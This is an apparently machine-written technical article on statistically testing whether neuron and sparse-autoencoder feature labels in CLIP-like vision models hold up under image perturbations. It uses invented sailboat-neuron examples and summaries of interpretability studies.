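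Suppose a tester makes nine noisy versions of each of 30 sailboat photographs, for a total of 270 pictures. Versions of the same photograph tend to produce similar activations. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the 270 pictures provide about as much information about the mean activation as 270 / (1 + 8 × 0.8) ≈ 36 independent ones. An analysis that treats all 270 as independent gives a standard error too small by a factor of about 2.7.

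The bootstrap handles this correctly if it draws photographs and not copies:

1. Draw 30 sailboat photographs with replacement, and do the same for the comparison photographs.
2. Include every version of each photograph drawn, clean and perturbed.
3. Compute the AUROC on the clean and on the perturbed versions and subtract.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 90% of the differences.

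Near-duplicates from the web, such as two crops of one press photograph, should count as one photograph.

This procedure understates the uncertainty when the separation is perfect. If all 30 noisy sailboats rank above every comparison picture, each resample gives an AUROC of exactly 1, so the interval has no width. But even with no failures among 30 pictures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

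Thirty photographs per group are often too few. By a standard approximation, the 90% interval around an AUROC of 0.95 is about ±0.05 with 30 photographs in each group and ±0.02 with 200. Testing the same photographs before and after the change usually narrows the interval for the difference somewhat.

### Choosing neurons and pictures without bias

Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing an explanation on different data from those that produced it. In a perturbation test, this also helps avoid overstating the effect of the perturbation. The pictures with a neuron's highest clean activations rank there partly by chance, because some detail of lighting or position happens to raise the activation. Any change to the picture is likely to disrupt that detail and lower the activation.

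A neuron's activations on sailboats might have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If noise replaces each picture's deviation from that mean with a new random one, the mean over all sailboats stays at 3. But the mean for the pictures that were in the top tenth before the noise falls from about 4.75 to 3, giving an activation ratio of 0.63. A tester who used only those pictures would report a large loss, even though noise did not lower the neuron's average response to sailboats. The local firing rate of Goodfellow and colleagues has the same bias because it starts from inputs that activate the neuron almost maximally.

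The remedy is to split the photographs into three sets before the work begins. The tester uses the first set to label the neurons and the second to select those with a high clean AUROC. The perturbation results come only from the third set, which the tester collects by concept, without looking at activations.

### Why "no significant change" is not invariance

Quiroga and colleagues propose a test for invariance based on the analysis of variance. They start from the usual assumption of no effect, in this case that a neuron's mean activation is the same under every transformation, and call the neuron invariant unless the test rejects that assumption. They concede that this starting point may seem strange, but defend it because many networks were trained or designed to be invariant.

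Both invented neurons count as invariant under this test. The p-value is 0.17 for the neuron that loses half of every activation and 0.11 for the one whose activations no longer distinguish sailboats from kitchens. Six pictures are too few for the test to detect even changes this large. The test also treats the clean and noisy versions as unrelated pictures, so the differences between pictures hide the effect of the noise.

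Correcting for many neurons makes this worse. When testing several activations at once, Quiroga and colleagues divide the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). For the 2,560 channels in the layer that Bocini studied, a level of 0.05 becomes 0.00002. This is a sensible way to avoid wrongly concluding that a neuron changed, but it is counterproductive for showing stability, because every neuron added to the study makes it easier for all of them to pass as stable.

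An equivalence test requires evidence that a neuron is stable. Before looking at the results, the tester sets the largest acceptable loss, for example a drop of 0.05 in AUROC. With a drop of that size, a picture of something else outranks a sailboat in five more of every 100 pairs than before. The neuron passes only if the whole 90% interval for the change is above −0.05. Because a rise in AUROC is acceptable, only the lower end of the interval matters, so the chance of wrongly passing a neuron is about 5%. The margin for an activation ratio should have both a lower and an upper limit, such as 0.8 and 1.25.

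| Change in AUROC | 90% interval | Significant change? | Loss below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 | No | Not shown |
| −0.15 | −0.19 to −0.11 | Yes | No |

The neuron in the top row shows a statistically significant change, but one too small to matter. The neuron in the middle row has the same estimate, and its change is not significant. However, the data are still consistent with a loss of 0.09, so this neuron needs to be tested on more pictures.

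For example, in the random-baseline study, Korznikov and colleagues trained each kind of SAE three times and tested whether the fully trained ones did better. The difference was not significant in 19 of 60 comparisons on two practical measures. In one of those 19, the single best feature predicted a concept with an accuracy of 0.721 for the trained SAE and 0.692 for one with a frozen random decoder. The 90% interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from −0.01 to 0.07. Three runs are therefore too few to tell whether the frozen-decoder SAE is as good as the trained one or seven percentage points worse.

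Correcting an equivalence test for many neurons works in the right direction, because it makes it harder for each neuron to pass. If 2,560 neurons were all exactly at the margin, about 128 would pass by chance at the 5% level, and a stricter level reduces this number. Dividing 5% by 2,560 gives a level of about 0.00002, which requires more than a thousand resamples to resolve. Testing only ten neurons, chosen in advance, requires a level of 0.005.

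Each test can use the ordinary 5% level if the claim is that one neuron stays within the margin at every planned perturbation setting, because the neuron then has to pass all the tests. If the claim is only that the neuron passes at one or more settings, the tester has to correct for the number of settings.

### A model results table

These invented results for a sailboat neuron illustrate the scoring and comparisons. The control column gives the median AUROC of 20 matched neurons, each scored on its own concept, and the CLIP column gives the AUROC of the model's similarity to "a photo of a sailboat".

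| Change | People recognise | Ratio, sailboats | Ratio, others | AUROC | 90% interval for change | Controls | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Noise 0.02 | 100% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Noise 0.05 | 99% | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.97 | −0.03 to 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Noise 0.1 | 97% | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.92 | −0.10 to −0.02 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
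| JPEG quality 50 | 100% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| JPEG quality 20 | 98% | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.96 | −0.04 to 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| White border, 30 pixels | 100% | 1.02 | 3.10 | 0.81 | −0.23 to −0.11 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With a margin of 0.05, the neuron passes at both compression settings and the two lower noise levels, even though it loses 39% of its mean activation at a noise level of 0.05. At a noise level of 0.1, the interval includes the margin, so the result is inconclusive. The controls fall by a similar amount at that level, so the loss isn't specific to this neuron.

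The white border causes a clear failure that would not have shown up in the activation ratio for sailboats. Neither the controls nor CLIP's similarity score drops comparably, which suggests that the problem is specific to this neuron and borders.

Below the table, the tester should state the margin, the pooling method, the number of photographs in each group and how many the recognition check removed. If the median AUROC of the random directions varies between settings, it should have its own column. The results for optimised changes, the Contextual Dependency Score for shifted crops, and the label change rate with its resampling baseline should go in separate tables because they measure different things.

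### One number or a profile

Reducing such a table to one number, which is especially appealing in a study of thousands of neurons, can hide whether a neuron still picks out its concept. Of the two invented neurons, only the dimmed one still picks out sailboats, yet the average of activation ratio and AUROC is 0.75 for both. Multiplying the two scores or taking the lower one also fails to distinguish the neurons, since either method gives 0.5 for both.

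This also happens with real neurons. Bocini's sailboat and Trump neurons have the same InterpScore despite very different components, and Bocini recommends reporting the components alongside the composite score.

A composite score is harder to defend when its parts don't rise and fall together, because the choice of weights can then change the result. This is mostly the case for SAE features in vision models. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE designs, three image encoders and three sets of pictures. One encoder was SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. They scored each SAE on seven measures, including how well it rebuilds the original activations, how few features it uses at once and how similar its directions are to each other.

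Two of the seven are meant to measure interpretability more directly. The monosemanticity score measures the similarity among the images that activate a feature. For the autointerpretability score, one model captions each square of a 4 by 4 grid laid over each image. A language model then describes the feature from the captions and activations of five images, and predicts its activations on ten others from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

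Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and only one of the three had the expected sign. The two interpretability scores were not among them. The SAE with the highest average autointerpretability score, 0.43, had the second-lowest monosemanticity score of all 27.

However, the 27 SAEs are not independent observations. All nine SAEs of a design have almost the same number of features active at once, so any correlation with that number mainly reflects differences between the three designs. Pooling the designs can also hide patterns within them. Among the nine SAEs of the simplest design, the correlation between the two interpretability scores is −0.65, calculated from the published values, so it is even harder to treat them as measures of the same thing.

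The disagreement doesn't show which measure is right, and there is little evidence for the autointerpretability score. Chiaburu and colleagues compared it with the judgements of 16 people on two features, "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, the correlation between the language model's scores and the people's was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Half of the images used to test the language model's predictions were among those that activate the feature most, and the other half were random. This resembles the sampling that made correlation fail the extra labels test.

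A measure that agrees with people's judgments in one part of a network may not agree with them in another either. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) rated neurons by the visual similarity of the images that activated them most. To check this measure on an image classifier, they had people pick which of two new images would activate a neuron. The measure predicted people's choices fairly well in early layers (an AUROC of up to 0.71) but not in later ones, so they restricted the rest of their analysis of the network to an early layer. Neurons with labels like "sailboat" are typically in late layers.

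None of these studies perturbed pictures to test a feature's label, so a good interpretability score can't replace a perturbation test. If a study has to rank thousands of neurons by one number, the highest severity at which a neuron stays within its margin is better than an average, provided it is calculated separately for each kind of perturbation. For the sailboat neuron in the model table, that severity is a noise level of 0.05. This measure is easy to interpret and needs no weights, and a good result under compression can't offset a failure with white borders.

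## What a pass or a failure says about the interpretation

When a neuron labeled "sailboat" fails a perturbation test, the label may be wrong, or the failure may come from the pictures, the encoder or the score. A pass is also ambiguous, because the perturbation may have preserved both the sailboat and some other feature that activates the neuron.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The table lists five common causes in the order it makes sense to check them. A tester who has run the controls already has the numbers needed to check the first three.

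| Observation | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| People no longer recognise the concept in many perturbed pictures | The perturbation removed the concept | Drop these pictures and their clean originals, then score the rest |
| Control neurons and CLIP's own similarity to the label lose as much AUROC as the neuron | The whole encoder degraded | Lower the severity until CLIP's similarity recovers, then retest the neuron |
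| The activation ratio falls but AUROC stays high | The response shrank but still discriminates | Scale the neuron down by the same factor on clean pictures and measure how far CLIP's embedding moves |
| Noise and blur lower the AUROC, but shuffling tiles hardly does | The neuron tracks a texture, not the object in the label | Show the texture without the object, and the object without the texture |
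| Pictures of some unrelated thing also activate the neuron strongly | The neuron serves several concepts | Group the strongly activating pictures, label each group and test each label |

A test should measure whether the whole encoder degraded. In *PISA*, He, Yang and Wang (2026) report that CLIP's features stay very similar under noise, more so in a ResNet-50 version than in ViT-B/16. But they judged this by looking at feature maps, and they went on to use only the ResNet's first convolution. Heavy corruption clearly does change the final embedding, since the study of concept bottleneck models found an average similarity of 0.72.

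For example, the invented sailboat neuron in the model results table failed when a white border was added. The border raised the neuron's activation on pictures without sailboats. The results in the table rule out a lost concept, a degraded encoder and a weaker response to sailboats, which leaves two explanations. The neuron may track a simple visual pattern that sails and borders share, or it may respond to a second concept, such as picture frames. Testing more pictures without sailboats can distinguish between these explanations.

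| Pictures without sailboats | Mean activation relative to clean pictures |
|---|---|
| White border | 3.10 |
| White border with rounded corners | 1.20 |
| Black border | 1.10 |
| White triangle pasted in the middle | 3.00 |
| Paintings in wooden frames | 1.05 |

These results fit "white shapes with sharp corners" and count against "picture frames". If the new label is right, white tents should activate the neuron and sailboats with lowered sails should not. The tester should check this on new photographs.

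### Why a pass does not prove the label

A neuron labelled "sailboat" that actually responds to open water can pass both the clean test and most perturbation tests, because noise, compression and most crops leave the water visible. To detect the wrong label, the tester has to change what the picture shows by separating the boat from the water.

| Picture | Neuron tracks sailboats | Neuron tracks water | Neuron needs both |
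|---|---|---|---|
| Sailboat at sea | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sailboat on a trailer in a car park | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Open sea | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Empty car park | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary perturbation test uses pictures like those in the top and bottom rows, where the three neurons respond identically. Their responses differ for the sailboat on a trailer and the open sea. "Sailboat at sea" would be a better label for the neuron that responds only when both the boat and the sea are present.

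Photographs of sailboats in car parks are rare, so the tester may have to edit pictures. Editing leaves traces that a neuron might respond to. A sham edit, such as repainting a patch of sea as sea, gives a fair baseline.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built two synthetic collections of picture pairs that differ in exactly one attribute or object. For example, a bird has a plain belly in one picture and a striped belly in the other. They first match each attribute to the SAE features that best fit human annotations. An attribute can have several features, because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. They then compute, for each pair,

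δ = A(edited picture) − A(original picture)

where A is 1 if at least one of the matched features is active and 0 otherwise. The average of δ should be close to 1 when the edit adds the attribute and close to −1 when it removes it.

For example, suppose an editor removes the boats from 100 harbour pictures. A sailboat feature that is active on 90 of the originals and 5 of the edited pictures has an average change of −0.85. A water feature that is active on 90 of the originals and 88 of the edited pictures has an average change of −0.02, although it may have matched the annotations as well as the sailboat feature did.

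In SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings, larger dictionaries fitted the annotations better but tended to respond less correctly to the edits. A close statistical match therefore does not guarantee that a feature tracks the attribute. Klotz and colleagues also report that, of the measures they compared, only their matching score and edit-based score reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Single neurons in a transformer are rarely exactly zero, so it makes more sense to compare their activation values directly.

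The tester also has to guess which cues to separate from the concept. Brain researchers have the same problem when they look for regions that respond to a concept. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) describes a system that asks a language model for things likely to appear alongside the concept, then uses pictures of those things as controls. It reports that many regions identified in earlier work may respond to these correlated things rather than to the concept. For a sailboat neuron, the controls might include pictures of harbours, flags, kites and the horizon.

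### Tests with generated images

Text-to-image models can supply many test pictures. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate pictures from each proposed label and measure how reliably those pictures activate the neuron. For one neuron in an ImageNet classifier, the same strongly activating photographs had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beard pictures and 0.98 for the coat pictures, so only the coat label passed.

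In a larger classifier, the average activation rate was 58% for labels from CLIP-Dissect and 86% for labels from the new method. This comparison favours the new method because it uses the activation rate to discard bad labels.

The same test could easily miss the water neuron. An image generator asked for "a sailboat" will almost always put it on water, so the activation rate would be high. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also checks how well a neuron separates random pictures from those generated from its label, but this doesn't help if few of the random pictures show water. The prompts have to ask for boats without water and water without boats, for example "a sailboat on a trailer in a car park" and "open sea with no boats". People should check the generated pictures, because the generator may add a boat anyway.

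Testing one cue at a time may not be enough. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports a test of two image classifiers on generated pictures of cues that misleadingly suggest the class "ox". The classifiers' "ox" scores separated real oxen from these pictures less well when the pictures combined several cues.

A tester can also change the cue and keep the object. Dreyer and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier on embeddings from a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions. Two of the most influential SAE features responded to a red or pink hue in the background. Adding red to the pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, although the correct diagnoses had not changed. Adding grain instead would have left the hue in place and probably not revealed the problem.

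The same paper describes a way to find such cues without guessing. Dreyer and colleagues took pictures that CLIP confidently matched to the wrong ImageNet class and looked for SAE features that contributed far more to the match than they do for real members of the class. The usual cut-off is three standard deviations above the average. They checked the flagged features by hand and found over 220 failures with four kinds of cause: ambiguous words, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", lettering in the picture, and things that often appear with the class.

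### CLIP neurons that combine unrelated concepts

A label can also be correct but incomplete. Gandelsman and colleagues followed each neuron's contribution through the later attention layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 to the output and found that a single direction in the embedding space approximates this contribution well. Texts are embedded in the same space, so the researchers could describe the direction as a weighted sum of words. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the top four words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet".

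If a tester labels such a neuron "yacht" and compares yachts with kitchens and dogs, the label could pass at every noise level. Even including some cars in the comparison set may not reveal the problem. Suppose the neuron is as active on cars as on yachts, inactive on everything else, and cars make up 10% of the comparison pictures. The AUROC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which looks like a good result, but against cars alone it is 0.5. Separate results for each kind of comparison picture are therefore more informative than a single overall AUROC.

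These overlaps affect CLIP's output. For several pairs of classes, Gandelsman and colleagues took the 100 neurons most relevant to telling the classes apart and collected words that those neurons link to the wrong class. A language model used the words in descriptions of scenes with the right class, and an image generator made pictures from the descriptions. The researchers removed pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one. The table compares the average number of pictures per 100 that CLIP misclassified with the number when the words came from random neurons.

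| Picture shows | CLIP chose | Words from relevant neurons | Words from random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 0.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the pictures didn't fool CLIP, but the relevant neurons were a much better guide to misleading cues than random neurons were. Combined concepts may be common in these models. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models encode more concepts than classifiers trained on class labels, and links this to polysemantic directions in their embeddings.

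### Labels beyond the top activations

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can't show whether its label also fits its weaker activations, or whether other images of the concept activate it at all. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across a whole collection of images.

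Labelling 50,000 pictures for one concept is expensive, at about $600. It is also sensitive to mistakes, and the paid raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If 50 of the pictures show sailboats, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 40 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others.

The researchers reduced the cost about fortyfold with two techniques. First, they used SigLIP to choose the pictures likely to matter most for the correlation, then weighted the results to correct for this choice. Second, they used each rating as evidence to update the probability that a picture shows the concept. If that probability is 5% before anyone rates the picture, it rises to 66% when all three raters say yes. It rises to only 15% when two of three say yes, although a majority vote would count the concept as present.

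The main study tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers, with 180 pictures per label and three raters per picture. Even the best method's labels had an average correlation with activation of only about 0.2, or about 4% of the variance. A label that is either present or absent can't predict every difference in activation, but 4% is still very little. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations.

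Neither network was a CLIP model, so the figure may be different for CLIP. Still, a label that explains this little of a neuron's behaviour can pass a perturbation test if the tester uses only pictures that strongly activate the neuron.

### How well people name and locate features

Hand labelling assumes that people can tell from examples what a neuron or feature tracks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this with 377 people and SAE features from six vision transformers. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active and a synthetic image. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

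The click score is 50 if the heatmap value at the chosen point equals the picture's average, and 100 if it is the highest in the picture. For example, if the average is higher than 70% of the pixel values and the value at the chosen point is higher than 91% of them, the score is 50 + 50 × (91 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 85. Agreement is the average similarity, measured with a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

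| Model | Locating | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People located CLIP's features well above chance, but agreed less on names for them than for the classifiers' features. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet they were worst at locating them and agreed least on their names, so a researcher's certainty about a label is weak evidence for it.

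Models whose features are active in small, well-defined regions had higher locating scores (rank correlation 0.91), but with only six models this is a rough indication. All the pictures were clean, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's descriptions would still fit if noise were added.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in two-choice experiments like Borowski's, which show people both weakly and strongly activating examples. When they replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the activation range, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32, though they should have been left guessing. They apparently did this by ruling out the picture that resembled the weak examples. The 50% baseline in such studies can therefore be too low, and by a different amount for each model.

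### Whether fragility refutes an interpretation

Suppose a sailboat neuron stops separating grainy sailboats from other grainy pictures, and a tester has ruled out the other causes. Researchers disagree about whether this refutes the label.

On one view, a concept detector has to be invariant. A grainy photograph of a sailboat still shows a sailboat, so a neuron that responds only to clean photographs must be tracking something else, such as the crisp lines of the rigging. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2019) applies this standard to a neuron that is active on photographs of parrots but also on optimised pictures of very different things. It calls the neuron ambiguous and proposes training networks to have more consistent neurons. Bocini builds invariance into the definition of interpretability by making robustness a quarter of the score.

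*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that units often activate only weakly for the concepts they supposedly represent, and that researchers' claims about what units represent are too vague to test.

The opposing view is that a neuron can represent a concept on ordinary images without doing so on all images. People also stop recognising sailboats when an image is noisy enough, but we don't conclude that they lack the concept. On this view, an interpretation should state the range of images for which it holds. Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron had a significant effect on CLIP's output for fewer than 2% of images, so a description can be useful even if it applies to only a small share of them.

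There is some evidence that stability and interpretability are correlated. Klindt and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 and found that neurons with higher interpretability scores were less sensitive to it. But they measured sensitivity as the largest absolute change in a neuron's response, so neurons could look stable just because their activations were small. A correlation across neurons also can't settle what the word "represent" should require.

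Stating a range is better because it turns a dispute about definitions into a claim that a test can refute. This works only if researchers fix the range before testing and define it by features of the pictures. If they can exclude each kind of picture on which the neuron fails, no result will count against the label. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) takes a more formal approach for concept bottleneck models. It calculates how large a change to an input can be before the answer might differ, using randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original one.

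A failure outside the range can still be important. If CLIP still matches the grainy pictures to "sailboat" when the neuron no longer distinguishes them, other parts of the network must be supplying the information. The neuron then can't explain how CLIP recognises grainy sailboats, though it may help to explain how it recognises clean ones.

For the invented neuron, the model results table supports the claim, for example, that in photographs without borders, with noise of up to 0.05 or JPEG quality of at least 20, the neuron is more active on the sailboat in at least 96% of pairs. That claim is true even if the neuron tracks white shapes with sharp corners, in which case anyone using it to find sailboats in photographs of a campsite would get many tents.
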